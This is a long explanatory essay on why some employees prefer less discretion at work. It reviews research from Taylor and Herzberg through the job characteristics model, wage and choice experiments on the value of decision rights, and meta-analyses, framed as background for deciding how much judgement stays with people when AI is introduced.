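# Autonomy, responsibility and routine at work: why some employees prefer less discretion, and what this means for AI

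## What are autonomy, responsibility and routine in a job?

Autonomy at work, or discretion, is the freedom to decide how to do a job, when to do it or what to work on. Since the mid-twentieth century, many psychologists and management writers have argued that employees want more of it, and employers have redesigned many jobs on that assumption. But some employees prefer set tasks and clear rules, and would rather someone else answered for the result. How many people feel this way, and why, matters for AI at work because employers who introduce it have to decide which tasks and decisions, and how much of the blame, stay with people.

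O*NET OnLine, the US Labor Department's database of occupations, describes two insurance jobs that differ in how much judgement they require. In *Insurance Claims and Policy Processing Clerks*, the work is mostly checking. A clerk makes sure a claim form is complete, calculates the amount and sends the claim on for payment or investigation. If a customer wants a policy reinstated, the clerk checks the application against the criteria and approves it if it meets them. The adjusters in *Claims Adjusters, Examiners, and Investigators* settle claims by judgement. They read police reports, interview witnesses, estimate damage, negotiate with claimants and sometimes attend the trial. They can pay claims only up to a set authority level, and within that level they hold a decision right, the authority to make a particular choice.

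Respondents for both jobs answered similar questions about their work. The adjusters' answers come from a 2022 survey of people in the job, according to O*NET OnLine's *Updates* page.

| Most common answer on | Claims clerks | Claims adjusters |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of repeating the same tasks | "Extremely important" (59%) | "Extremely important" (63%) |
| Freedom to make decisions | "Some freedom" (32%) | "A lot of freedom" (57%) |
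| Effect of their decisions on co-workers or the company | "Important results" (39%) | "Very important results" (72%) |
| Setting their own tasks, priorities and goals | "Some freedom" (40%) | "Some freedom" (50%) |

The adjuster's job is about as repetitive as the clerk's, but the jobs differ in how much the worker may decide and how much those decisions matter. Adjusters have plenty of freedom in resolving a claim, but much less in choosing what to work on. The figures don't measure which job people would rather have. Adjusters usually need a degree, and their median pay was $36.92 an hour in 2024, against $22.55 for clerks in 2023, so a clerk who would prefer the adjuster's job may just want the higher pay.

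People often confuse routine, lack of discretion, responsibility and accountability. Routine is work that repeats and follows a known procedure. Lack of discretion means somebody else has already fixed the method, the timing or the choice. Responsibility means being the cause of an outcome and feeling that one is. Accountability means having to justify the outcome to others who can reward or punish. According to *An accountability account* (Hall, Frink and Buckley, 2015), a person can feel responsible alone, but accountability normally requires somebody else to answer to. The evaluation need not take place, as long as the person expects that it might. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has studied accountability since the 1980s, described it to the journalist Julie Beck as a matter of who must answer to whom, for what, and under what ground rules.

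The amount of discretion employees have makes a large difference to how they can defend their actions. Suppose the clerk and the adjuster each approve a claim that turns out to be fraudulent. Both have helped to cause the loss, but the clerk has a complete defence if she followed the checklist, while the adjuster can cite only his own judgement. A clerk who mistypes a sum must still answer for the error, even though she decided nothing, so a lack of discretion does not remove accountability altogether.

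### From Taylor to job enrichment

Around the start of the twentieth century, the American engineer Frederick Taylor developed scientific management, a system for separating decisions about work from the work itself. Managers studied each task, planned it at least a day ahead and gave the workman written instructions on what to do, how to do it and how long to take. If he met the target, he earned 30 to 100 per cent more than his ordinary wages. Taylor argued that the system also made managers responsible for at least half the problem of getting the work done, when practically all of it had previously been the workman's. He was in effect offering workers more money and less responsibility in exchange for their discretion.

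Many workers disliked the terms. Parker (2014), in *Beyond Motivation*, cites a strike at Watertown Arsenal, a factory where Taylor had helped to install the system. She also links simplified jobs more widely to absenteeism and turnover. In coal mining, her other example, small groups of miners, each with several skills, had run their own stretch of the coal face. After conveyor belts and cutting machines arrived, 40 to 50 men worked a whole seam under supervision, each repeating a single task. Conditions underground were too unpredictable for this fixed sequence of tasks, and the change led to conflict and lower output.

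Henry Ford thought the critics had misjudged the ordinary worker. In his 1922 autobiography, excerpted in New Learning Online's *Henry Ford on His Car Factory*, he admitted that repetitive labour terrified him but supposed that it did not terrify most people. The average worker, he wrote, "wants a job in which he does not have to think". Ford was an employer who needed a great many such workers, and he moved from saying that people tolerate repetition to saying that they want not to think, which is a stronger claim. Still, this is a fair statement of the view that later reformers set out to overturn.

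Their remedy, in the 1960s and 1970s, was job enrichment, which meant redesigning a job so that the worker plans and decides more of it. Herzberg (1968), in *One More Time*, distinguished this sharply from giving people more to do. In his example, moving someone from washing dishes to washing silverware adds a little variety but no discretion. Herzberg wanted managers to remove controls while keeping accountability, and to make each person more accountable for their own work. Greater accountability was therefore part of job enrichment from the start, and he listed it among the things that motivate people.

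Herzberg's main case was a large corporation that employed correspondents to answer letters from stockholders. Supervisors had checked and signed every letter and dealt with the difficult questions themselves. Over two months, the company changed this for one group. Correspondents now signed their own names, and supervisors checked only about a tenth of the more experienced writers' letters. The company held each correspondent personally responsible for quality and accuracy, which had been the job of the supervisor and a verifier. The group's performance kept falling at first, and Herzberg thought this was because the new responsibilities made people uncertain. Performance recovered in the third month, and by the end of six months the group was outperforming a control group and liked its work much more than before.

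That is decent evidence that people can come to like a job they were nervous about, but weaker evidence about what they would have chosen, because Herzberg advised managers not to involve employees directly in redesigning their own jobs. He also conceded that not every job needs enriching.

### The job characteristics model

Herzberg's theory had no measure of how enriched a job was, and it made no allowance for people who might respond differently. Hackman and Oldham (1976), in *Motivation through the Design of Work*, tried to supply both. Their job characteristics model became the standard account of why discretion motivates, and it starts from five features of a job:

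- Skill variety is the range of different skills and activities that the work requires.
- Task identity is the extent to which the worker completes a whole piece of work, from beginning to end.
- Task significance is the effect of the work on other people. Tightening nuts on aircraft brakes has more of it than filling boxes with paper clips, even if the skill is the same.
- Autonomy is freedom in scheduling the work and in choosing the procedures. In the terms used above, this is discretion over when and how, and not over what.
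- Feedback is clear information, from the work itself, about how well one is doing.

These features act through three psychological states. Variety, identity and significance make the work feel meaningful. Autonomy makes the worker feel responsible for the results, because they depend more on her own decisions and less on the boss's instructions or a manual. Feedback gives her knowledge of the results. When all three states are present, a worker who does well learns that she has personally succeeded at something she cares about. That feels good, so she tries to do it again. Hackman and Oldham expected the process to work best in people with high growth need strength, a questionnaire measure of how much a person wants challenge, learning and independence from work.

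They combined the five features, each on a scale from 1 to 7, into a single number:

Motivating potential score = (variety + identity + significance) / 3 × autonomy × feedback

A job that scores 6 on variety, identity and significance, 5 on feedback and only 2 on autonomy has an overall score of 60, on a scale from 1 to 343. The first three scores are averaged, and the average is multiplied by autonomy and feedback (6 × 2 × 5). Raising autonomy from 2 to 5 would lift the overall score to 150, while raising variety from 6 to 7 would lift it only to about 63. Because autonomy multiplies everything else, a job with very little of it scores low however varied and significant the work is.

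A job that scores 150 is not necessarily two and a half times as motivating as one that scores 60. Hackman and Oldham tested the model on 658 employees in 62 jobs at seven organisations, and compared their formula with a plain sum of the five ratings. The sum did slightly better, with a correlation of 0.67 with satisfaction about opportunities for growth, against 0.63 for the formula (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). They judged the differences too small to matter in practice. But on a plain sum, the same change in autonomy raises the job's score only from 25 to 28, and their data give no reason to prefer the formula's much larger increase.

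The link between autonomy and felt responsibility was also weaker than the model predicted. Autonomy alone accounted for 17 per cent of the variation in how responsible people felt. Adding the other four features raised the figure to 33 per cent, and all five had nearly the same correlation with felt responsibility, between 0.34 and 0.37. *The Importance of the Critical Psychological States in the Job Characteristics Model* (Behson, Eddy and Lorenzet, 2000) pooled 13 studies and found a slightly higher correlation for autonomy than for the other features, at 0.39, though one study supplied 6,405 of the 8,964 people. Workers can evidently feel responsible without much say in their work, because it matters to others or because they can see how it turned out.

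Parker reports that later research has largely failed to support the multiplying formula, but a review of 259 studies found that most or all of the five features are associated with higher satisfaction and motivation. Most of those studies questioned people only once, which makes cause hard to establish, but longer studies and workplace experiments also support this link.

Hackman and Oldham treated responsibility as a benefit, which matters for understanding why a person might refuse discretion. They defined it as the degree to which a worker feels "personally accountable and responsible" for results, so their measure combined an inner feeling with accountability to others. One of the statements they used to measure motivation was "I feel bad and unhappy when I discover that I have performed poorly". An employee who agrees counts as better motivated. She often is, but she is also describing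 distress, which the model does not count as a drawback. Behson and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between felt responsibility and job satisfaction, so most people who feel responsible do not seem to suffer for it, though an average like this is consistent with many who do.

### What discretion is worth to a worker

A fuller account needs both columns. The one below is a deliberate simplification, made to keep the later arguments in order, and none of the researchers above has proposed or tested it:

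Value of discretion to the worker = better decisions + pleasure of choosing − thinking effort − expected blame − pay risk

Discretion can improve decisions by drawing on workers' knowledge. Parker notes that people doing a job often have information their supervisors lack and can respond to problems faster than a specialist, and that enrichment seems to improve performance most where the work is unpredictable. Much of that gain goes to the employer, so the benefit to the worker is only the part that reaches her, perhaps as a bonus or as fewer angry telephone calls. The pleasure of choosing is worth whatever she would pay to make the decision herself even if the result were no better.

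The disadvantages of discretion include thinking effort, which is the work of weighing up a case that a checklist would have settled. Expected blame is the chance that a decision goes wrong and the employee is blamed for it, multiplied by how much that would hurt her. It includes self-reproach, which may partly explain responsibility aversion, a reduced willingness to decide when the outcome also affects other people. Pay risk arises when her earnings depend on how her decisions turn out.

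Suppose an insurer offers a clerk the right to settle small claims by her own judgement. In this invented example, better decisions are worth $8 a week to her and the pleasure of choosing is worth $10, while the extra thinking costs her $6 and the less certain bonus costs her $4. She would make 50 decisions a week, one in a hundred would lead to a reprimand, and she would pay $20 to avoid each reprimand, so expected blame costs her $10 a week. The total is 8 + 10 − 6 − 4 − 10, or minus $2, so she turns the offer down. If her supervisor then agrees to stand behind any reasonable decision, and this halves the expected blame, the total becomes plus $3 and she accepts. She likes choosing just as much in both cases, but a manager who saw only the refusal might have concluded, like Ford, that she did not want to think.

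The trade-off also differs for each kind of discretion. Employees who choose when they work usually risk little blame for it, but deciding how to settle a disputed claim can expose them to a great deal. A clerk can therefore sensibly want to choose her own hours but not want to decide how claims are settled.

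## How much do people value making their own decisions at work?

The dollar values in the clerk's example are imaginary, but economists have tried to measure some real ones by looking at wages. If most people dislike following orders, employers should have to pay more to fill jobs that involve a lot of it. Economists call this extra pay a compensating wage difference.

In practice, workers with better conditions often earn more rather than less. *Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements* (Mas and Pallais, 2017) found that Americans who could vary when they started and finished work earned about 6 per cent more than similar workers who could not. This is probably because workers whose skills are in demand get both better pay and better conditions, and wage data do not record enough about skill to separate its effect on pay from that of flexible hours. The higher pay is therefore not good evidence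 that people dislike flexible hours and accept them only for extra money.

Even an accurately measured compensating wage difference would not show how many people like a kind of work. Suppose 25 workers in 100 prefer set tasks. If employers offer only 20 jobs with set tasks, they can fill them all without paying extra. If they offer 60, they have to raise pay until 35 people who would rather have discretion accept. The premium then reflects how much extra pay the last of those 35 needed. Economists have therefore turned to experiments, where they can control the options people choose between.

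### Choosing between two jobs

In a stated-preference experiment, people choose between imaginary jobs, and researchers infer from their choices what they would give up for each feature. Maestas, Mullen and colleagues (2018) ran one with 1,815 American workers for *The Value of Working Conditions in the United States*. Each person chose one job from each of ten pairs. Most of the jobs closely resembled the person's current job, but the two in each pair differed in pay and in two other features, such as paid leave and control over the schedule. Pay varied at random, up to a quarter above or below the person's own wage. Respondents had to assume that the jobs were otherwise identical.

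Suppose a worker picks a job with independence at $19.50 an hour over a job with well-defined tasks at $20. Independence must be worth at least 50 cents an hour to her. If she refuses the same trade at $19, it is worth less than a dollar. Ten choices are too few to find each person's price for every feature, so the economists pooled all the choices and estimated how strongly each feature, and pay, influenced them. If β is the influence of a feature and δ the influence of pay (measured on a logarithmic scale), then:

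Willingness to pay, as a share of the wage = 1 − e^(−β/δ)

With a β of 0.2 and a δ of 5, for example, the average worker would give up about 3.9 per cent of her wage for the feature. If β is zero she would give up nothing, and if it is negative she would pay to avoid the feature. Maestas and colleagues estimated these values:

| Change in the job | Value as a share of the wage |
|---|---|
| Ten days' paid leave instead of none | 16.4% |
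| Moderate instead of heavy physical activity | 14.9% |
| Mostly sitting instead of heavy physical activity | 12.0% |
| Setting one's own schedule | 9.0% |
| Evaluation of one's own performance instead of the team's | 6.4% |
| Opportunities for training | 5.1% |
| A relaxed instead of a fast pace | 4.4% |
| Option to work from home | 4.1% |
| Independence instead of well-defined tasks | 3.8% |

Control over how to work comes last in this table, far behind control over when to work. For someone on the sample's average wage of $29.92 an hour, the first is worth about $1.14 an hour, the second about $2.69, and ten days' paid leave about $4.91. Ten days are about 4 per cent of the working year, so workers were willing to give up far more pay than they would earn in that time. The economists suggest that workers also value paid leave because it lets them take time off without fear of losing their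 jobs.

Respondents would pay more to be evaluated on their own work, instead of their team's, than they would pay for independence. This suggests that workers don't simply want less accountability. One reading is that people object more to being held responsible for things they cannot control than to being held responsible in general.

The value workers place on independence varies widely with education and age. Those with no more than a high-school education valued it on average at 0.1 per cent of the wage, statistically indistinguishable from zero, while those with a college degree valued it at 5.8 per cent. The figure was between 2 and 5 per cent for each age group under 62, and 11.2 per cent for older workers. But an average near zero can mean that nobody cares, or that some people would pay for independence and others would pay about as much to avoid it. These estimates do not distinguish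 the two cases, so they cannot show how many people prefer less discretion. The wording also forces a choice between well-defined tasks and the freedom to decide how to do them, although a real job might offer both and a worker could reasonably want that.

People's answers about imaginary jobs were consistent with the jobs they actually held, which makes the answers easier to trust. Those who set their own schedules valued doing so at 10.6 per cent of the wage, about four percentage points more than those who did not. Those who had independence at work also valued it more than those who did not. People may have looked for jobs that suited them, and may also have come to like what they had, as Herzberg's correspondents did.

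Maestas and colleagues collected these answers in the winter of 2015–16 and published the final version of the study in 2023. Kathleen Mullen, one of the economists, told the University of Oregon's news service that a new survey might find that people value working from home more because of the pandemic, and perhaps flexible schedules too. If she is right, control over when and where they work now matters even more to people, relative to control over how they do the work.

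### A choice inside a real job application

Mas and Pallais put the same kind of question to job seekers. In 2016 they recruited telephone interviewers for a national call centre, advertising in 68 American metropolitan areas. During the application, each person chose between an ordinary nine-to-five weekday office job and one randomly selected alternative. The hourly pay of the two jobs differed by $0 to $5. The economists assured applicants that their choice would not affect their chances of being hired.

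When Mas and Pallais offered some applicants two identical jobs and marked one as unavailable, 13 per cent chose the unavailable one. Someone clicking at random would choose it half the time, so about a quarter of applicants were probably inattentive. Without a correction, careless answers would look like strong and unusual preferences, and would make any minority seem larger than it was. Mas and Pallais estimated the rate of inattention for each comparison and adjusted for it.

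After the adjustment, about 60 per cent of applicants placed no value on setting their own days and times for a 40-hour week. The quarter who valued it most would have given up at least 10 per cent of their wages. On average, applicants would have given up only 48 cents an hour, or about 3 per cent of a typical offer. The applicants were mostly women, and about three-fifths were unemployed, but a separate survey of a nationally representative sample gave similar results.

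The same applicants strongly disliked having the employer set their hours each week at a week's notice. On average they would have taken a 20 per cent pay cut to avoid it, and almost 40 per cent would have refused it even for 25 per cent more pay. Mas and Pallais traced this to evening and weekend work, and found that unpredictability mattered little. Most applicants therefore cared little who set their schedule as long as it was decent, and valued control highly only as protection against someone else's bad decision.

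In one version of the job, applicants could work as many hours as they liked, up to 40 a week. The median applicant slightly preferred a fixed 40-hour job, although the difference was small enough to be chance. An estimated quarter of applicants would have needed at least $1.58 an hour in extra pay to take the job that let them choose their hours. This is surprising, because anyone who took that job could still have worked 40 hours. Some may have worried that a job with flexible hours would come without benefits, but the median value applicants placed on choosing their hours was still close to zero when both jobs were part-time.

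To find out why, Mas and Pallais asked a group of online workers to make the same choice and explain it. Those who preferred fixed hours typically said that they would otherwise find it hard to make themselves work as much as they wanted to. One wrote, "I like it when someone tells me how long I should work." The survey was small and informal, and most respondents wanted the flexibility. But the comments give a sensible reason to refuse flexibility even when it costs nothing, since a person who expects to be tempted to stop early may be better off without the option.

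### Paying to keep a decision

People may choose a job with more autonomy because they enjoy making decisions, because autonomy has practical benefits, or both. A parent, for example, may want to set her own schedule only so that she can take her children to and from school. Economists call the value of the enjoyment alone the intrinsic value of a decision right, and nobody can observe it from an ordinary job choice.

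Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, designed a laboratory game to isolate it. Their participants were mostly students in Zurich, who played for real money:

1. One player, the principal, starts with the right to run a project. A second player, the agent, could run it instead. Whoever runs the project chooses one of two versions of it and an effort level from 0 to 100. Effort is just a number, which sets the percentage chance of success, and the player running the project pays for it.
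2. The agent privately chooses an effort level. Without seeing it, the principal names the lowest effort at which she would hand over the project. If the agent's effort reaches that minimum, he runs the project. Otherwise she keeps it.
3. The principal also chooses the version and the effort she will use if she keeps control. Her choices now define two gambles, one from keeping the project and one from handing it over at exactly her minimum. She should be indifferent between keeping control and handing over at this point.
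4. Later, the experimenters show her the two gambles among many others, without mentioning the project. For each gamble she states the smallest certain payment she would accept instead. The payment rules make it in her interest to answer honestly.

In one round, success paid the principal 220 points if she ran her preferred version of the project and 190 if the agent ran his. Failure paid 100 in either case. If she kept control and chose an effort of 60, which cost her 36 points, she had a 60 per cent chance of 184 points and a 40 per cent chance of 64, an average of 136. If the agent ran the project with an effort of 40, she had a 40 per cent chance of 190 and a 60 per cent chance of 100, which also averages 136. A principal who cared only about her average winnings would therefore hand over control once the agent's effort reached 40.

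Suppose she will hand over the decision only if the agent's effort is at least 60. Handing over at 60 would bring her 154 points on average, so she is indifferent between 154 points without the decision and 136 with it. Deciding seems to be worth 18 points to her, but she may see the two gambles differently because she is nervous about risk or cares what the agent earns. The last step deals with this, because her certain payments reflect those attitudes but there is no longer any decision to keep. If she still values the gamble from handing over more highly, the difference measures how much she values making the decision herself.

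On average, the 69 principals valued the gambles they got by handing over the decision 16.7 per cent more than the gambles they got by keeping control. The difference was positive for 83 per cent of them and negative for 16 per cent. Doubling all the sums at stake roughly doubled the value of deciding, so it was more than a small fixed amount that principals attached to taking part in the game. Superstition does not seem to explain it either, since 91 per cent of principals would pay nothing to roll for themselves the dice that settled their winnings.

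Bartling and colleagues do not argue that people value every decision right. Principals paid less to decide when their interests conflicted with the agent's, perhaps because it is unpleasant to make a choice at someone else's expense. The researchers also cite earlier evidence that some people hand over a choice between a fair and an unfair outcome, which lets them avoid responsibility. The method could understate such reluctance, because even a principal who badly wanted to hand over the decision could only set the lowest possible minimum. Principals did so in about 16 per cent of rounds, but a follow-up test suggested that their wish to hand over was almost never stronger than that minimum could show.

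### Power or self-reliance?

A principal in this game might enjoy controlling what happens to the agent, dislike depending on the agent's decision, or just want to carry out her own plan. At work, an employee who wants power needs subordinates, but one who wants to carry out her own plan could be content without any.

Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, separated them by repeating the game with different agents. Of the 274 principals in France and Japan, some faced a human and others faced a bot, a simple program that chose its effort at random. In a third version, the bot made the decisions, but a human who had no say received the agent's winnings.

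Principals who like having power should value control more when their decisions affect a person than when they affect only a bot. Principals who dislike depending on other people should value it more when the agent is a human than when a bot decides on a human's behalf. Neither difference significantly increased the value of control in either country. In Japan both appeared to reduce it slightly, although the evidence was weak. Principals facing only the bot still valued control at about 37 points in France and 41 in Japan. Across all three versions of the experiment, 89 per cent of principals put a positive value on control.

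Ferreira and colleagues attribute this to self-reliance, the desire to carry out one's own decision. Their conclusion that power mattered little is firmer than this explanation, because they define self-reliance as whatever remains after removing the other two motives. It could therefore include anything else that makes people favour their own plan. They ran further tests to check that a dislike of randomness was not responsible. They acknowledge that Neri and Rommeswinkel, using a different game, found that people did care about independence from others. But both experiments give little support to the idea that people want to make decisions mainly for power.

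### People who would pay not to choose

The Zurich game is demanding, and running a project involves more than making a choice. *Choosing (not) to choose* (Freundt, Herz and Kopp, June 2026) uses a much simpler method. The 1,422 online participants first made ten choices between pairs of gambles. The experimenters kept one gamble the same and raised or lowered the top prize in the other until they found two gambles that the person liked equally.

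Each participant then decided whether to choose between these two gambles herself or let an anonymous participant, whose payment was fixed, choose for her. Over ten rounds the experimenters varied the price of choosing, and in some rounds they paid people to choose. Since the participant liked both gambles equally, she could not expect a better result by making the choice herself. If she paid to choose, she must have valued the choice for its own sake, and if she gave up money to avoid it, she must have disliked it.

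A little over half paid to choose, but more than a quarter paid not to. Freundt and colleagues also checked the result among the participants whose answers were most consistent, repeated the experiment in a Swiss university laboratory with higher stakes, and ran a version in which a coin toss replaced the anonymous participant:

| Group | Would pay to choose | Would pay nothing either way | Would pay not to choose |
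|---|---|---|---|
| All online participants | 53.8% | 19.1% | 27.1% |
| Most consistent participants | 54.7% | 23.4% | 21.8% |
| Students in the laboratory | 45.5% | 31.7% | 22.8% |
| Online participants with a coin toss | 46.7% | 22.1% | 31.3% |

On average, online participants would pay about 5 per cent of the gamble's value to choose for themselves. That figure combines those who wanted to choose, and would pay 14 per cent on average to do so, with those who would pay 9 per cent to avoid choosing. An employer who saw only the overall average might give everyone a little more choice, which would please the first group at the expense of the second.

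Some of the reluctant participants may have been confused or careless. They made up 27 per cent of the whole sample and 22 per cent of its most consistent half, which suggests that error explains some of the reluctance but not most of it. The researchers had already excluded 370 people for whom they could not find two equally appealing gambles. The sums in the online experiment were also tiny, with an average price of choosing below seven pence. The students in the laboratory played for larger sums, and almost as many of them were reluctant.

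A harder problem is that some people may like leaving things to chance. Handing a choice to a stranger is a bit like tossing a coin, and earlier experiments found that a sizeable minority would pay for a random choice between gambles. Freundt and colleagues accept that their experiment cannot separate this from a dislike of choosing. The distinction may matter less at work than in theory, since someone who would rather toss a coin than decide is still unlikely to welcome more discretion.

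The average price of choosing fell from 67 points to 33 when the alternative was a coin toss instead of another person's decision. Freundt and colleagues infer that some people object to having another person decide for them. Ferreira and colleagues found no such effect when they replaced a human agent with a bot. The two games differ in so many ways that it is hard to say which result is the better guide. In both games, people on average still paid to decide when no other person would have decided for them.

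Bartling and colleagues found that 16 per cent of people placed a negative value on deciding, while Freundt and colleagues found 27 per cent. The reason for the difference is not obvious. Part of it may be that a principal in the Zurich game was running a project of her own, which gave her something to be attached to, whereas choosing between two equally good gambles offers little beyond the act of choosing. Freundt and colleagues also think their method is better at removing practical benefits, which would otherwise make people look keener to choose than they are. If so, 27 per cent is the better estimate of how many people dislike choosing in itself.

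### From gambles and schedules to jobs

People who dislike choosing between gambles do not necessarily want less discretion at work. Freundt and colleagues isolated one term in the earlier equation, the pleasure of choosing, by removing nearly everything else. The options were equally good, so choosing could not lead to a better decision. Participants had little to think about, nobody to blame them and no customer who might suffer. Even under these conditions, the pleasure of choosing was negative for 27 per cent of people.

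Including the missing terms could raise or lower that share. A claims clerk who dislikes choosing might still accept discretion because she is tired of applying a rule she knows is wrong. Another might enjoy choosing but refuse discretion because she could lose her job over a mistake. The number of decisions matters too. Freundt and colleagues suggest that each additional choice may be worth less than the one before, as with most things people consume. If so, someone who enjoys the first decision of the day could find the fiftieth a burden, and an experiment about a single choice would not show this.

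Preferences about schedules are also an imperfect guide, because a worker who can set her own hours but does not want to can usually fall back on nine to five. But if the rules do not settle a disputed insurance claim, someone has to, and an employee with discretion cannot always decline to use it. The 60 per cent of call-centre applicants who put no value on flexible scheduling are therefore better described as content with a normal week than as wanting someone else to decide. The quarter who wanted extra pay to choose their number of hours come closer to wanting someone else to decide.

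Surveys of work values, such as the International Social Survey Programme's, ask people in many countries how important it is to them that a job is secure, pays well or lets them work independently. But a respondent can call all three very important without having to give anything up. She may also value independence for its practical benefits. Freundt and colleagues compared their participants' choices with five established questionnaire measures of autonomy and control, and found no significant relationship with any of them. Most of these questionnaires ask how much control people feel they have rather than how much they want, so the result does not discredit surveys of work values. It does mean that a high score on such a questionnaire is poor evidence that someone would pay to make a decision. The job choices in Maestas and colleagues do put a price on independence, and people valued it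 well below paid leave and lighter work.

The best single estimate is that about a quarter of people would rather not choose, even when choosing carries no blame and takes almost no effort. The share ranged from roughly a tenth, in experiments in France and Japan, to just under a third, when the alternative was a coin toss. Another fifth to a third, in the experiments that counted them separately, did not care enough to pay either way. About half actively want to choose, so Ford was wrong about the average worker. None of these studies measured how many people would refuse discretion over how they do their own job. A quarter is a reasonable starting point for that too, but the figure probably varies a good deal with education and with what happens to the employee when a decision goes wrong.

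## Does a job with more discretion satisfy everyone?

Employees are on average more satisfied in jobs with more discretion, even if a quarter of people dislike choosing. *Integrating motivational, social, and contextual work design features* (Humphrey, Nahrgang and Morgeson, 2007) pooled 259 studies of 219,625 people. The five features of the job characteristics model, which include autonomy over how and when to work, had an average correlation of 0.41 with job satisfaction. According to SHRM, an American human-resources association, autonomy and social support from supervisors and co-workers were the study's two best predictors of satisfaction. People with more autonomy also performed better and felt less exhausted.

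A correlation of 0.41 allows for many exceptions. If both scores follow a bell curve, someone whose job scores above average on one of these features has about a 63 per cent chance of being more satisfied than average, and a 37 per cent chance of being less satisfied. Many of the less satisfied may like the work and dislike the pay or the boss. But discretion could also make some people unhappy even if it raises satisfaction on average. Suppose that each extra point of discretion raises satisfaction by 0.6 points for three-quarters of employees and lowers it by 0.2 points for the rest. Satisfaction then rises by an average of 0.4 points (0.75 × 0.6 − 0.25 × 0.2). If the two scales have the same spread, this is close to the correlation Humphrey and colleagues found, so their result is compatible with a sizeable minority who would be happier with less discretion.

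Satisfied people may also describe their jobs more generously, which would produce a correlation even if discretion had no effect. *Work Matters* (Grant, Fried and Juillerat, 2012) describes a study of bank tellers that is better evidence of cause. The tellers had complained that they were "glorified clerks" who needed a supervisor's signature for any withdrawal over $100. Managers gave them more kinds of transaction to handle, let them approve withdrawals if the account held enough money, and told them about their errors. Managers also put the teller's name on each receipt, so customers could take a mistake to the person who had made it. Six months later the tellers were more satisfied and more committed to the company, while tellers at a comparison bank had not changed. Supervisors' ratings of the first group's performance also rose after a period of adjustment, and stayed higher for at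 least four years.

*Work Redesign* (Campion, Mumford and colleagues, 2005) cites a manufacturer that introduced lean production, a system for standardising the flow of work. Employees lost autonomy and used fewer of their skills, and they became less committed to the company and more depressed about their jobs. This case and the tellers' case both support the average effect, though the tellers had asked for a change like the one they got.

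According to self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed, people have basic needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness (connection with others). This is a reason to expect that everyone would benefit from more discretion. Hagger and Star (2026), in *Self-Determination Theory and Workplace Outcomes*, pooled 192 studies of 93,552 employees to test the theory at work. Employees who felt that their leaders supported these needs reported better outcomes, such as satisfaction and engagement (an association of 0.59, on a scale similar to that of a correlation), and somewhat less burnout and turnover (−0.19).

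But autonomy in this theory means volition, the sense of acting willingly, which a person can have without any discretion. A claims clerk who thinks the checklist is sensible may follow it willingly. Hagger and Star also found that people who felt competent were much more likely to value their work for its purpose (a link of 0.52). The link for autonomy was 0.17, too small to distinguish from zero. Routine work can make people feel competent, perhaps more reliably than work where the right answer is unclear. So the meta-analysis is good evidence that employees do better when they feel capable and willing, but much weaker evidence that they need to make more decisions.

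The results varied a good deal between studies. Support from leaders was more strongly linked to good outcomes in for-profit companies than in public services, and in individualist countries than in collectivist ones. All the data were correlational, and 157 of the 192 studies measured people only once. Comparing groups of studies shows that setting matters, but it cannot identify which individuals would prefer less discretion.

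### Who departs from the average?

In 1965 Arthur Turner and Paul Lawrence published one of the first attempts to relate the content of jobs to how workers felt about them. They rated 47 jobs for variety, autonomy, responsibility, skill and contact with other people, and studied 470 workers who held them. They expected workers in jobs with higher ratings to be more satisfied and miss fewer days. Grant and colleagues report that this was true only in small-town factories. In the city factories, the ratings did not predict satisfaction or absence.

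In 1968, the American psychologists Charles Hulin and Milton Blood argued that many urban manual workers did not share the middle-class belief that responsibility and hard work are good in themselves. A more demanding job would therefore have little appeal for them. This was an important objection to job enrichment because it suggested that reformers had assumed everyone shared their tastes. But a factory's location is a crude guide to its workers' values. City workers might also have had different employers, pay or unions, any of which could have affected how they felt about a demanding job.

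Researchers then began to measure what each person wanted, using a measure called growth need strength. In one version of the questionnaire, respondents see 12 pairs of imaginary jobs and mark on a five-point scale which job they prefer and how strongly. Each pair contains one job that offers growth and one that offers something else, such as "a job where you are often required to make important decisions" and "a job with many pleasant people to work with". The person's score is the average of the 12 answers.

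The questionnaire makes people choose between job features, so someone who picks pleasant colleagues over making decisions may like both and like the colleagues more. It also combines the wish to decide with the wish to learn and be challenged, but some people want to learn a difficult skill without wanting to decide how to use it.

### The bank study and the larger test

Oldham, Hackman and Pearce (1976), in *Conditions Under Which Employees Respond Positively to Enriched Work*, gave this questionnaire to 201 employees in 25 clerical jobs at a large city bank. They expected enriched work to help most when employees wanted growth and were content with their pay, job security, supervisor and co-workers. They reasoned that someone worried about her pay would have less attention for interesting work.

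They compared the quarter of employees with the highest growth need strength with the quarter with the lowest, and split each group by satisfaction with these surroundings. The table gives the correlations in each group between job enrichment and three outcomes. At this bank, pay within a grade depended on merit and length of service, so salary adjusted for length of service was a second measure of performance.

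| Growth need strength | Satisfaction with surroundings | Supervisor's rating | Adjusted salary | Internal motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | −0.19 | −0.06 | 0.15 |
| Low | High | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| High | Low | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| High | High | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

Employees who wanted growth and liked their surroundings performed better in richer jobs, while those who wanted little growth and disliked their surroundings seemed to perform slightly worse in such jobs. Oldham and colleagues concluded that people in the second group find a complex job very poorly suited to their needs and respond well to a simple one.

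The second half of that conclusion goes well beyond the data. The groups contained between 22 and 41 people, and even with no real link, a group of 25 would produce a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.19 about a third of the time. Oldham and colleagues reported 60 correlations of this kind, using different measures of satisfaction with surroundings, and only one was both negative and statistically significant. That was a correlation of −0.43 between enriched work and supervisors' ratings, among employees who had low growth need strength and disliked their co-workers. Among employees with equally low growth need strength who liked their co-workers, the correlation was 0.41. This makes it hard to describe people with low growth need strength as suited to routine, since they apparently did well or badly in enriched jobs depending on whether they liked their co-workers.

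Even the employees who wanted little growth and disliked their surroundings were, if anything, slightly more motivated in richer jobs. "Low" desire for growth was relative to others at this bank, so the bottom quarter may have cared less about growth than their colleagues did without disliking it.

Tiegs, Tetrick and Fried (1992), in *Growth Need Strength and Context Satisfactions as Moderators of the Relations*, ran a much larger test, with 6,405 employees in a variety of jobs. They criticised earlier researchers for relying on small samples and for splitting people into subgroups. Their own method, moderated regression, uses everybody's answers at once. In its simplest form the equation is:

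Satisfaction = a + b × enrichment + c × growth need strength + d × (enrichment × growth need strength)

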